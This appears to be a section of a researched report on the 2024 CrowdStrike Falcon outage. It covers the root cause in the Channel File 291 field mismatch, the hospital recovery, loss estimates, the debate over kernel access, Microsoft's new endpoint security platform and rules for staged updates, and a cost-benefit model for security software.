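Most of what outsiders know about the cause comes from CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Microsoft checked the last step, the crash itself, using crash reports from customers' machines. The account of how CrowdStrike tested and released the update comes only from the company.

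### How CrowdStrike delivers detection rules

CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, is an EDR system. The company changes Falcon's code by releasing new versions of the program. Between versions, it sends customers content updates describing new attack behaviour for the existing code to look for. Adam Meyers, a CrowdStrike vice president, told the hearing that the company released 10 to 12 of these updates every day.

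CrowdStrike has its own names for the parts of this system:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Sensor | The Falcon program on a customer's computer, including its kernel drivers |
| Template type | A blank form for one kind of detection rule. It is part of the sensor's code and sets which fields a rule can use |
| Template instance | A detection rule, which is the form with its fields filled in. Each field holds a pattern to compare with one piece of data from the computer |
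| Channel file | A data file that brings a set of rules to the sensor, which stores it on disk |
| Content Validator | A program at CrowdStrike that checks new rules before release |
| Content Interpreter | The part of the sensor that reads the rules and compares them with activity on the computer |

A field can also hold a wildcard, which accepts anything. The sensor then has no need to look at the data for that field.

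The faulty update was a new version of Channel File 291, which contains rules about named pipes, a Windows feature that programs use to pass data to one another. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*, the company wanted to detect malicious pipes it had recently observed. Channel files sit in a folder for drivers and have names ending in .sys, as drivers do, but they contain only data.

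### Twenty inputs for twenty-one fields

CrowdStrike released version 7.11 of the sensor on 28 February 2024, with a new template type for named pipes. The template type defined 21 fields, but the code that collected the data supplied only 20 inputs. This mismatch could do no harm until someone wrote a rule with a real pattern in the 21st field, which did not happen for almost five months.

All 12 automated test cases used rules with a wildcard in the 21st field, so they never made the sensor look for a 21st input. On 5 March the template type also passed a stress test, which used a rule that matched any possible value. Such a rule is suitable for checking whether a new feature overloads a computer, but it could not expose a missing input. CrowdStrike sent customers the first rule that day and three more in April. All four also had a wildcard in the 21st field, and they worked.

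One of the two rules that CrowdStrike added on 19 July had a specific pattern for the 21st input. The Content Validator approved it because it checked the rule against the definition, which stated that the sensor would supply 21 inputs. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company released the rules because of the March test, the Validator's approval and the success of the earlier rules. It had not first tried the new rules in a working sensor.

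The new file began reaching customers at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows notified Falcon's driver of activity on a named pipe, the driver assembled its 20 inputs and the Content Interpreter tried to read a 21st.

The inputs were a list of memory addresses, each pointing to a piece of text. In the crash that CrowdStrike analysed, the number just after the 20th address was not a valid memory address. The driver checked only whether the number was zero, a common sign of a missing value. It was not, so the driver tried to read from that address. CrowdStrike had designed the Interpreter to recover from bad content, but according to the Windows crash report, the usual error handling cannot catch this kind of fault. Because the driver was running in kernel mode, Windows stopped the whole machine.

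Microsoft confirmed from its crash reports that the driver had made an out-of-bounds memory read and that Channel File 291 was present. It did not trace how the file's contents led to the bad read, so the explanation of that link depends on CrowdStrike's analysis.

The July file contained rules, and the sensor supplied the inputs. The programming error had been on customers' machines since they installed version 7.11. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) describes the mismatch differently, as an update that provided 21 input fields to a sensor that expected 20, which makes the July file sound like the source of the error.

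### A smaller version of the error

Suppose a template type has three fields: the name of a program, the name of the pipe it opens and the name of the user's account. By mistake, the code supplies only the first two. A program called notes.exe then opens a pipe called "print". Position 1 of the interpreter's list holds the address of the text "notes.exe", and position 2 holds the address of "print". The list ends there, and the next position in memory happens to hold the number 5,317, left over from some other task.

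The first rule matches any program, a pipe called "evil" and any account. The interpreter compares "print" with "evil", finds no match and stops without reading position 3.

The second rule matches any program, any pipe and the account "guest". The interpreter now has to check the account name, so it takes 5,317 from position 3, treats it as the address of a text and tries to read from that address. If the address is invalid, the computer crashes. Otherwise, the interpreter compares "guest" with unrelated data and probably carries on.

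A validator that checks rules only against the form's three fields will approve both. Testers could try a thousand rules like the first without seeing a problem, but running the second once would probably crash the test machine. The programmer could also make the interpreter check the list's length before reading from it, so that the second rule would fail without crashing the computer.

### What Microsoft's certification covered

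Microsoft certifies drivers through its Windows Hardware Quality Labs programme. To pass, vendors must run tests that include fuzzing and automated code analysis. CrowdStrike put every new version of its sensor through this process, using the newest channel files at the time.

CrowdStrike released the first rule for the new template type a week after version 7.11 and the faulty rule more than four months later, so neither existed when the company certified that version. The certified driver already contained the flaw, but the tests included no rule that would reveal it. The 19 July update changed only data, so it did not require a new certificate.

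CrowdStrike's own precautions also did not cover content updates. The company released new sensor versions in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But content updates went "to all customers in one session", Meyers told the hearing. He said the company had not treated them as code because they were only configuration information. The antivirus industry had made the same distinction before McAfee's signature file disabled Windows in 2010.

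### Why withdrawing the file did not repair the computers

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty rules at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing them. Computers that connected after that were unaffected, as were Macs, Linux machines and Windows machines with older sensors. The affected computers already had the file containing the rules on disk. Falcon's driver loads early in the start-up process, so when a crashed computer restarted, the driver read the same file and could crash Windows again.

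Computers could recover by themselves if they stayed running long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave manual instructions for those that could not.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the repairs at ECU Health, a group of nine hospitals in North Carolina. The first reports of crashes came in at 1:30 a.m. local time, three minutes after CrowdStrike withdrew the file. The executive on call did not hear of the problem until 3:40. Of about 14,500 devices, 8,647 crashed. The IT department told staff to restart their computers twice. Restarting fixed most of them, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand.

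The technicians started each of these computers in safe mode, deleted the faulty channel file and restarted the machine. Some computers first required a recovery key for BitLocker, the Windows feature that encrypts disks to protect them from thieves. Starting a computer in an unusual way, such as in safe mode, can trigger this requirement. Every encrypted disk has its own key, which somebody has to look up and type in. Where safe mode did not work, the technicians started the computer from a Linux USB stick and deleted the files from there. As a last resort, they reinstalled the system.

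About 700 of ECU's servers were much easier to fix because they loaded a fresh copy of a standard system every time they started. Once the corrected file was available, restarting them was enough. Staff used these servers to reach applications, including patient records. The records system kept running throughout, partly because the update arrived at night, when few people were using it and many of the servers were idle. However, staff could not open it on their own computers if those had crashed.

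ECU closed its last command centre after about 30 hours. CrowdStrike began offering an automated repair on 22 July, and a week later the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update. That number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the recovery was close to complete by then.

### CrowdStrike's six findings

The root cause analysis lists six findings. CrowdStrike had most of the fixes in place or close to release by early August 2024.

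| What CrowdStrike found | Fix | What the fix would have done in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the build process compared the number of fields with the number of inputs | An automatic comparison, in use from 27 July | Exposed the mismatch before the release of version 7.11 |
| The Content Interpreter did not check the length of the input list | A length check, added on 25 July, and code that supplies all 21 inputs | Prevented the crash |
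| Tests of the template type used only wildcards in the 21st field | Tests with a real pattern in every field | Probably crashed a test machine before the February release |
| The Content Validator assumed that there would be 21 inputs | New checks, due by 19 August, and a temporary ban on real patterns in the 21st field | Blocked the faulty rule |
| CrowdStrike did not test every new rule in the Content Interpreter | A test of each rule before release | Probably crashed a test machine in July |
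| New rules went to all customers at once | A staged rollout, and more control for customers over when they receive rules | Limited the number of crashes |

The length check is the most important of these because it would have prevented the crash even if every other precaution had failed. The comparison during the build, the better tests and the stricter Validator could each have caught the mistake earlier, but they work only if CrowdStrike finds the fault before release, and a staged rollout helps only after some computers have crashed.

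CrowdStrike could have learned some of this from its competitors. Eric Swalwell, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that held the hearing, cited Symantec's faulty 2007 update, which disabled Windows computers in China. He said that Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, built a way to restore computers automatically, and removed code from the kernel. The removal must have been limited, because Ormandy found in 2016 that Symantec's software was unpacking hostile files in the kernel.

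### How much a staged rollout would have helped

Green told Meyers he thought releasing the update in stages would have prevented the outage. The first computers to receive it would still have crashed, but a staged release could have protected nearly all the rest.

In the following example, the group sizes and waiting times are invented, and only the total of 8.5 million machines and the 78 minutes are real. Suppose CrowdStrike had divided the machines into four groups: 5,000 computers belonging to CrowdStrike and its testers, then 85,000 customers' machines, then 850,000, then the remaining 7,560,000. Suppose also that every machine crashes as soon as its group receives the file, and that CrowdStrike still needs 78 minutes to withdraw it.

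| Wait before each new group | Groups reached in 78 minutes | Machines crashed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8,500,000 | 100% |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 940,000 | 11% |
| 60 minutes | 2 | 90,000 | 1.1% |
| 120 minutes | 1 | 5,000 | 0.06% |

If the company waited 30 minutes between groups, it would release the file to the second and third groups within 60 minutes, before anyone had stopped the rollout. The result depends heavily on whether the wait is longer than the time it takes to notice a fault and react. Automatic monitoring could shorten that time, since a computer that stops reporting right after an update is easy to detect.

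Waiting two hours between groups would also give attackers more time to act, because the last 7.56 million machines would receive every new rule six hours late.

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to its own computers first, then to customers who signed up as early adopters, and then to everyone else. Before each step it gathers data on how the rules are working. Customers can delay the updates further or refuse them, and Meyers said that CrowdStrike cannot overrule them. He recommended the early group for test systems and a longer delay for critical ones, but warned that customers who wait do not get the newest threat information in the meantime.

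David Weston of Microsoft told SecurityWeek that safe deployment practices, which include staged rollouts, are "the best tool we have in the toolbox for stopping outages". He considered the choice between kernel mode and user mode a much smaller part of the problem.

A staged rollout reveals only the faults that appear during the rollout. CrowdStrike had released version 7.11 of the sensor in stages, but nobody noticed the missing input because no rule needed it yet. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar outage at Google Cloud in 2025. Google had rolled out new code in stages, but the code's fault appeared only when later policy data triggered it. Vendors therefore need to stage their data as well as their code.

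### Whether attackers could have used the flaw

The Chinese antivirus vendor Qihoo 360 argued that the bug, which made a kernel driver read the wrong memory, could also let an attacker take over the computer, according to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Dismisses Claims of Exploitability in Falcon Sensor Bug*. Qihoo compared Falcon's rule engine to a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and described it as Turing-complete, meaning that it could in principle carry out any computation. Qihoo claimed that an attacker with the right technique could use the engine to gain control of kernel memory and run code there. It cited the Duqu virus, which had done this through a font engine in Windows.

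CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) rejected the claim that attackers could exploit the bug. The bug let the driver read from a wrong address but not write to one. Even an attacker who controlled the value at that address would achieve little, because the driver only compared it with a pattern. The engine's matching operations run in a fixed order and cannot do general arithmetic or allocate memory. CrowdStrike said its own staff and two unnamed outside security companies had examined the matter.

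An attacker would also have needed to get a malicious channel file into the sensor. The sensor downloads these files only from a server with the expected certificate and checks each one against a hash. It then stores them in a folder that only administrators can change and raises an alarm if anyone alters the files. These safeguards are far better than those Koret found at Dr.Web in 2014, where anyone on the local network could replace the scanning engine.

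CrowdStrike's argument is stronger. The company traced the faulty value through the code and found no place where the value could do further damage. Qihoo's argument, as SecurityWeek reported it, relied on what such engines can generally do and included no working attack. Both companies had a commercial interest in the answer.

The protections around channel files do not cover a supply-chain compromise. The sensor gets both the file and its hash from CrowdStrike's servers, so an intruder who controlled those servers could have sent a malicious file with a matching hash. Before the fix, such an intruder could at least have caused the same crash on purpose. Andrew Garbarino, who chaired the hearing, said that if a routine update could do so much damage, a skilled and determined state could do more.

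### The scale of the outage

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024), published a day after the crash, estimated that the update had affected 8.5 million machines but did not explain how Microsoft reached that figure. Microsoft later noted that crash reports covered only some of the affected devices, because it collects only a sample of reports from customers who agree to share them.

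The update affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the disruption was widespread because CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, many of which run essential services. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Green, Garbarino Request Public Testimony From CrowdStrike CEO* (2024) named aviation, health care, banking, the media and emergency services among the sectors affected. According to PYMNTS's *Trending*, airlines cancelled 3,000 flights and delayed another 11,800, hospitals cancelled operations, and some emergency call centres had trouble handling calls.

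*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on American hospitals more closely. To detect ransomware, the researchers were already checking every few hours whether hospitals' internet services responded. They compared 19 July with the two weeks before it and found disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data, or 34%.

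Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 were directly connected to patient care, such as systems for monitoring unborn babies or viewing scans. Many of the rest, such as donation pages, mattered little to patients. Most services whose recovery the researchers could time were back within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days.

The timing makes CrowdStrike the likely cause of most of these failures. In one of their two methods, the researchers tested the connections that hospitals use to share health records. They found an average of six failures a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 on the day itself. But they studied only organisations that use Epic's records software, and they observed them from outside. A hospital may have coped with a failure that the researchers detected. They could also have missed disruption at hospitals like ECU's, where the records system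 stayed up but many ward computers went down.

### What the outage cost

The most widely cited estimate of losses from the outage is $5.4 billion, from Parametrix, a company that monitors cloud services and sells insurance against their failure. It covers only the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and leaves out Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes the figure as lost revenue plus extra expenses.

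Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) explains that the figure comes from the firm's own financial model, not from losses that the affected companies reported. The model draws on Parametrix's records of past outages and its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses. The estimate leaves out knock-on effects on other businesses, so Parametrix expected the true total to be higher.

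Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) divides the losses by sector. Health care companies lost the most, at $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. The six Fortune 500 airlines lost about $860 million, an average of $143 million each. Manufacturing, the largest sector by revenue, lost only $36 million. The outage disrupted about 125 of the 500 companies. CrowdStrike counted 298 Fortune 500 firms as customers that spring, so if both numbers are right, more than half of those customers avoided disruption.

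Insurers expected to pay only a small part of the losses. Parametrix put the insured share at 10% to 20%, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, based on earlier studies of how much cover large companies buy. Fortune (2024) reported that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter estimated $300 million to $1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risks, estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion using a catastrophe model and a database of insured companies, according to Artemis' *CyberCube estimates insured losses from CrowdStrike event at $400m to $1.5bn*. CyberCube thought insurers should expect losses on this scale once every two to six years, so the event was not extreme for them.

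These ranges overlap, but that is weak evidence for the $5.4 billion, since insured losses depend on what the policies cover as well as on the damage. Delta Air Lines' own figure also fits poorly with Parametrix's estimate. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Releases Root Cause Analysis of Falcon Sensor BSOD Crash* reported that Delta's chief executive put its losses at $500 million, which would be more than half of Parametrix's total for all six airlines. Delta may have suffered far more than its competitors, or Parametrix's model may have set the airlines' losses too low. Delta was also threatening to sue CrowdStrike at the time, which gave it a reason to give a high figure. CrowdStrike offered its customers about $60 million in credits to stay with the company.

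## The dispute over kernel access and update speed since the outage

Within days of the CrowdStrike outage, people asked why Microsoft let other companies run code in the Windows kernel, when Apple had largely stopped allowing this on the Mac. They also argued about how fast security vendors should send updates.

### Microsoft's appeal to its 2009 undertaking

A Microsoft spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the company could not legally wall off Windows as Apple had done with its own system, because of an understanding with the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law.

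Microsoft and security vendors had already argued over kernel access in 2006, when Symantec and McAfee complained about a feature of 64-bit Windows that stops drivers from altering the kernel's own code. Some antivirus products had relied on doing this, and the two vendors feared that Microsoft, which was starting to sell security software itself, would shut them out. In December 2009 Microsoft gave the European Commission a formal undertaking on several competition questions, including this one. It promised to document the application programming interfaces (APIs) that its own security products use in Windows, and to let competing products use them too. An API is a set of requests that one program can make of another, such as asking Windows to report every new process.

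Critics pointed out that the undertaking Microsoft cited commits it to equal treatment, not to kernel access. Microsoft could have built a user-mode interface, moved its own Defender onto it, and then closed the kernel to everyone. The Commission replied that Microsoft was free to adapt its security arrangements within competition law and had never raised a security concern about the undertaking with the Commission.

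The critics were right about the text of the undertaking, and Microsoft has since started on something close to what they described. But the undertaking did make it harder to move security tools out of the kernel, because Microsoft could not shut out CrowdStrike's driver and keep Defender's. It needed an interface good enough for its competitors and its own product, which took more than two years to build.

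After the outage, Microsoft advised keeping a minimal sensor in the kernel and moving the rest out, but it did not argue for an immediate ban on kernel access. In September 2024 it invited vendors and government officials to a summit on the subject. In *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change*, Watkiss described the summit from the point of view of Sophos, one of the vendors, as an early discussion that set no policy. Dozens of vendors later commented on the engineering. Microsoft told CRN that it would get full participation only if the process was "equal and transparent". In *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, Cimpanu (2026) wrote that Microsoft also involved its rivals in the design to avoid accusations that it favoured Defender.

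### What vendors feared losing

Vendors defended their drivers mainly on the grounds of visibility and resistance to tampering.

A user-mode product that gets no help from the operating system has to insert its own code into each program it monitors. Malware running inside the same program can find and remove that code. A kernel driver gets its reports from Windows, where ordinary malware cannot reach them.

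A driver can also protect the rest of the product, for instance by blocking other programs from opening or stopping the scanning service. text/plain's *Security Software* (2024) points out that an intruder with few rights who gets past this protection can then gain higher privileges and spread through the organisation.

Both arguments show that some code in the kernel has to collect events and guard the product, but not that every vendor has to write that code itself. If Windows supplied the same reports and protection, a vendor would lose little by giving up its driver.

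The vendors had a better argument about future attacks. After the September 2024 summit, the Slovak vendor ESET said that kernel access had to remain an option so that security products could keep detecting new threats. If attackers begin to abuse a part of Windows that Microsoft's interface does not cover, a vendor with its own driver can write a new detector instead of waiting for Microsoft, which sells a competing product.

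### How Apple and Linux handle it

Apple introduced its Endpoint Security framework in 2019 and began to phase out other companies' kernel extensions, the Mac's equivalent of drivers. A security product now runs in user mode and registers with macOS for the events it monitors. macOS only notifies the product of some events, but for others, such as a program launch, it holds the operation until the product allows or denies it. If the product does not respond before a deadline, macOS ends the product's process and carries on. In 2012, by contrast, Sophos's kernel module froze the whole Mac when its scanner stopped responding.

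Vendors give up some control when they use Apple's framework. Plushcap, summarising a post by the security company Elastic, says that the framework is simpler to use than a Windows filter driver but limits what a developer can do, while the driver offers fine control. Each product also needs special permission from Apple to use the framework. Vendors depend on Apple to keep their products working, too. In September 2024 the first release of macOS Sequoia interfered with security tools from CrowdStrike, SentinelOne and Microsoft.

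No Macs crashed in the July 2024 outage because the faulty rules were only for Windows. Macs would have been fine under any design, so the outage isn't evidence that Apple's is safer.

Linux has a compromise called eBPF, which lets a product load small programs into the kernel after a verifier has checked them. The verifier follows the possible paths through a program and rejects it if it might never finish or might read memory it isn't allowed to read. It checks for errors like the one that crashed Windows in July 2024, an attempt to read past the end of a list.

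CrowdStrike's Linux sensor, which can use eBPF or a conventional kernel module, had problems before the Windows outage. One customer said an April 2024 update left a group of servers running Debian, a version of Linux, unable to start. The customer said CrowdStrike took weeks to explain the failure, which involved a configuration it had not tested. In June, Red Hat, which sells another version of Linux, warned that computers with a particular new kernel could crash when running Falcon.

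The Red Hat case is more informative about eBPF because Falcon was using it at the time. The fault appears to have been in Red Hat's kernel, not in the program that CrowdStrike had loaded. eBPF's verifier protects the machine from the vendor's mistakes, but the verifier and the code around it are also in the kernel and can have bugs.

### The Windows endpoint security platform

Microsoft's answer is the Windows endpoint security platform, a set of user-mode APIs for security products. In June 2025, Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) announced that a private preview for selected vendors would begin in July. The platform became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, almost 28 months after the outage, according to Microsoft's *What's next* (2026).

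In its first release the platform covers four main areas:

- the file system
- processes
- the registry, which is the database where Windows keeps its settings
- the Object Manager, the part of Windows that keeps track of resources such as open files and running processes, and of which programs are using them

A product can request notifications of events in these areas and can block those events. Network traffic is not on Microsoft's list, so products need another way to inspect it.

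The vendor's program runs in user mode, but part of the decision still takes place in the kernel. *The Windows Endpoint Security Platform From the Outside* (Adrian, 2026) compares the platform with a traditional filter driver, where the program that started an operation has to wait while the vendor's user-mode service reaches a verdict. On the new platform, the vendor can turn its rules into decision graphs, which are branching series of tests, and give them to a Microsoft driver. When a program tries to open a file, that driver works through the tests immediately and allows or refuses the operation. Other events go into queues with a fixed memory budget, which the vendor's program reads without delaying anything.

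This addresses speed, one of Microsoft's reasons for allowing vendors into the kernel. It also means that the kernel still contains a program that reads rules written by security vendors, as CrowdStrike's Content Interpreter did. But Microsoft wrote this program, and all vendors share it.

Microsoft wrote the platform's driver in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. CrowdStrike's driver tried to read a 21st value that was not there. Ordinary Rust code would have detected the end of the list and stopped with a controlled error, but in the kernel even a controlled error can bring down the machine. In 2025, the security company Check Point found a crash of this kind in a different part of the Windows kernel, which Microsoft had rewritten in Rust. A fault in the platform's driver could affect the customers of every vendor that uses the platform, so Microsoft has to test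 it more thoroughly than any single vendor tested its own driver.

Microsoft has also planned recovery mechanisms that are supposed to restore the system if a security product or one of its rules causes trouble while Windows is starting. It describes them only in outline, and they have not yet been tested in a large failure.

A separate feature, quick machine recovery, is for computers that cannot start. After several failed starts, a computer enters the Windows Recovery Environment, a small separate system for repairs. In July 2024, many computers stayed there until a technician arrived. Quick machine recovery lets Microsoft send a fix to all the affected machines through that environment. It is on by default only in Windows 11 Home. An administrator has to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most of CrowdStrike's customers use.

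### Which products will use it

Microsoft published a list of the first products to adopt the platform:

| Vendor | Product | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Bitdefender Antivirus Free | Last quarter of 2026 |
| Sophos | Sophos Endpoint | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Falcon | First quarter of 2027 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Defender | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| ESET | ESET Endpoint Protection | February 2027 |
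| SentinelOne | Singularity | First half of 2027 |
| Trellix | Trellix EDRF | First half of 2027 |
| TrendAI | TrendAI Vision One | First half of 2027 |

These are dates for starting to use the platform, not for removing kernel drivers. Cimpanu expects the eight vendors' products to rely far less on drivers, but calls the move partial. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu said the platform would help the company "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on", which means the driver stays for now. A year earlier, CrowdStrike had promised a product ready for the platform, which did not rule out keeping a driver.

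Bitdefender calls the platform "an alternate foundation outside the kernel", which sounds more like a replacement. But the first product it lists is its free antivirus program, and it does not expect to offer the platform more widely until early 2027.

Vendors with customers on older versions of Windows still need their drivers for now, because the platform runs on Windows 11. Microsoft writes only of "reducing reliance" on kernel code. Until a product drops its driver, customers run both the old code and the new, which slightly increases the attack surface.

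### What the change would prevent

Moving code out of the kernel helps most when a product fails without being attacked. If Falcon had no driver, an error like that of July 2024 would crash only a user-mode program, which Windows could restart. The computer would be less protected until then, but hospital staff could still use it.

A false positive can lead a scanner to remove a vital Windows file, as McAfee's did in 2010, and this can happen even if the scanner runs in user mode. The new platform gives vendors an official way to block files and processes, so a rule that matched an essential Windows file could still stop a computer from starting. This is presumably one reason Microsoft built in a recovery mechanism for faulty rules.

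Attackers who exploit a flaw in a user-mode parser would not get directly into the kernel, unlike with Symantec's unpackers in 2016, but they would usually still get SYSTEM rights. To remove those rights too, the vendor has to sandbox the parser, which the platform makes no easier or harder.

Moving security software out of the kernel does not stop attackers from tricking it into misusing its privileges. The Defender flaws of 2026 were already in user mode, yet *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) describes one of them as giving attackers full control of the device.

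Moving security tools out of the kernel helps only a little against a compromised supplier. An intruder who controlled a vendor's update servers could still send malicious code to run as SYSTEM on every customer's machine. Without a kernel driver, the code would be harder to hide from Windows, but it could steal or destroy the same data.

By this account, the platform greatly reduces one kind of failure, the kind that caused the largest outage on record, and that seems worth two years of work.

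### Rules for gradual updates

Microsoft has also set rules for how vendors release updates, and these took effect well before the platform was ready. They apply to members of the Microsoft Virus Initiative, a programme for vendors that want to work closely with Microsoft on Windows. Under version 3.0 of the programme's requirements, which Microsoft described in June 2025, members must release security updates gradually, to one group of computers after another, and monitor the results. They must also test their incident response procedures. ESET says that vendors must meet these requirements to be members, and that they must document their processes.

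Vendors raised no public objection. CrowdStrike said it already met all the new standards, and SentinelOne said it had followed such practices for years. It may have helped that the announcement sets no minimum number of rollout groups and no minimum wait between them, although the benefit of a staged rollout depends heavily on that wait. The phrase "security product updates" is at least broad enough to include rules and signatures, which vendors had long exempted from their own precautions.

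There is still a case for fast updates. Attackers released the Witty worm and tried out RedSun about a day after the details became public, so a detection rule that reached the last group of customers two days later would have been too late for some of them.

Whether it is better to wait depends on how often a faulty update would disable a company's computers and how often the delay would let in an attack, and nobody knows either rate well. Suppose a faulty update would disable all of a company's computers once every ten years, and waiting a day before installing updates would avoid this. The wait is worthwhile only if lacking the newest rules for that day lets in an equally damaging attack less often than once every ten years. That is probably true for a hospital's monitoring stations, which open few files from outside, but it may well be false for a mail server, which handles strangers'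 files all day.

That is an argument for letting customers decide for each machine, as CrowdStrike now does. But many customers have no staff to make such decisions and will keep the vendor's default setting.

### The outages of November 2026

The same dilemma applies to patches for ordinary software, and AI has sharpened it by finding flaws faster. A run of seemingly unrelated failures brought this to public attention in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) surveyed them for the Associated Press in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. They reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI before attackers could use them, and that the rush could itself cause glitches.

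The individual cases fit that account unevenly:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365, including email | A server upgrade, and a "latent defect" in a network fix that Microsoft had begun to deploy in the summer |
| 13 November | The Federal Aviation Administration's network, which halted flights across the United States for more than four hours | A malfunction in the network |
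| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple's App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence attributed to security patching |

Only the NSA's outage has a stated link to flaws found by AI. In October, AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, which led to urgent calls to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" as expected during the patching that followed, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency itself referred to "scheduled routine maintenance", which is compatible with Clayton's account but does not suggest urgency.

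Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI. The US government and most of the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack. A few large failures in one week may be a coincidence, so they are weak evidence that hurried patching has become a major cause of outages.

The defect in Microsoft's network fix went unnoticed for months until an upgrade exposed it, much like the mismatch in CrowdStrike's sensor. Microsoft could have caught it earlier only by testing the fix under the conditions that the upgrade later created.

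Clayton's example does show a real drawback of updating quickly. The PHP patches were security updates rather than security products, but the people who installed them faced the same choice that antivirus customers have faced since the 2000s. The pressure to update quickly is unlikely to ease. On the day the NSA's network failed, US authorities urged organisations to install a fix for Java, another widely used programming language, after the start-up Calif used AI to help find a bug in it.

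### Who pays for a faulty update

Vendors would have a strong reason to be careful if they had to pay for the damage their updates cause, but so far it is unclear whether they have to.

The largest test of CrowdStrike's liability is the suit Delta Air Lines filed in a Georgia state court in October 2024, after cancelling about 7,000 flights over five days. CrowdStrike sued Delta in federal court at about the same time, arguing that the airline's own outdated systems caused its slow recovery. CrowdStrike's lawyers had earlier said that the contract limited the company's liability to a few million dollars.

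Delta accuses CrowdStrike of gross negligence, a much more serious failing than an ordinary mistake, because in Georgia a contract's limit on liability generally does not protect a company against that charge. The airline says CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tried the update on a single computer. CrowdStrike concedes in its root cause analysis that it had not tested the new rules in a working sensor, which gives Delta's claim some support.

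Delta also accuses CrowdStrike of computer trespass, saying that CrowdStrike changed its computers even though it had turned off automatic updates. The claim raises the old distinction between code and data, because in 2024 customers could delay new versions of the sensor (code) but not new rules (data). If a court decides that customers who refused new versions had also refused new rules, vendors will have to ask permission for rule updates, which they have long sent out several times a day.

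In May 2025 a judge let Delta pursue most of its claims against CrowdStrike, including gross negligence and trespass, without deciding whether they were true. In June 2025 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a lawsuit that passengers had brought against CrowdStrike, because federal law bars many state-law claims that relate to airlines' services.

Delta recovered from the outage more slowly than other airlines. In July 2024, the US Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta had treated its passengers, which it closed in June 2026.

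United Airlines has been in a dispute over insurance for its losses. Policies that cover the failure of a supplier's computers commonly pay only after a waiting period of several hours, and may distinguish between an attack and an accident. If a customer cannot recover its losses from the vendor, its insurer may not owe them either.

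## Whether protective software prevents more harm than it causes

Security tools have failed many times, from the Witty worm to the CrowdStrike update. A list of these failures cannot show that organisations would be safer without the tools, because it leaves out the occasions when the tools worked. A scanner deleting an infected attachment does not make the news the way a hospital full of crashed computers does.

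A fair comparison puts both in the same units, such as expected dollars per year:

**Net benefit = P − A − F**

P is the loss the tool prevents. A is the loss from attacks made through the tool, including attacks that misdirect its powers or come from a compromised supplier. F is the loss from the tool's own failures, such as crashes and false positives. The product's price and the time it takes from users also count against it, but they are easier to measure, and the example below leaves them out.

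### One company and ten thousand

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company without an EDR product has a 10% chance each year of a break-in that costs $2 million, and the product would stop 60% of such break-ins. In one year out of 200, attackers get in through the product itself, which also costs $2 million. In one year out of 20, a faulty update stops the company's computers and costs it $400,000.

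Now suppose 10,000 companies use the product and the faulty update hits all of them on the same day. Each company still loses $400,000, but its customers cannot go to a competitor, because the competitor's computers have crashed too. Say this causes another $800,000 of harm to other people for each company.

| Yearly average per company | For the company | For society |
|---|---|---|
| P: 10% × 60% × $2 million | $120,000 | $120,000 |
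| A: 0.5% × $2 million | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| F: 5% × $400,000, or 5% × $1.2 million | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Net benefit | $90,000 | $50,000 |

The product is worth having in both columns, but the shared failure cuts its value to society by almost half. If the harm to others were more than $1.8 million per company, the product would do more harm than good overall, but each company would still gain by buying it.

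The yearly average also doesn't show that the whole $12 billion loss comes in one day, after 19 years with none. If the same failures happened at different times, about 500 companies a year would have an outage, and competitors could serve their customers until they recovered.

Shared use can also raise the benefit. A vendor that sees a new attack on one customer can protect the others, and stopping ransomware at one hospital prevents a surge of patients at nearby hospitals. The example leaves out both effects, so it may understate the product's benefit.

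Nobody has good figures on all three terms for real tools. The best evidence on P concerns antivirus software on PCs, and the best evidence on A concerns VPN gateways and firewalls.

### What antivirus software prevents

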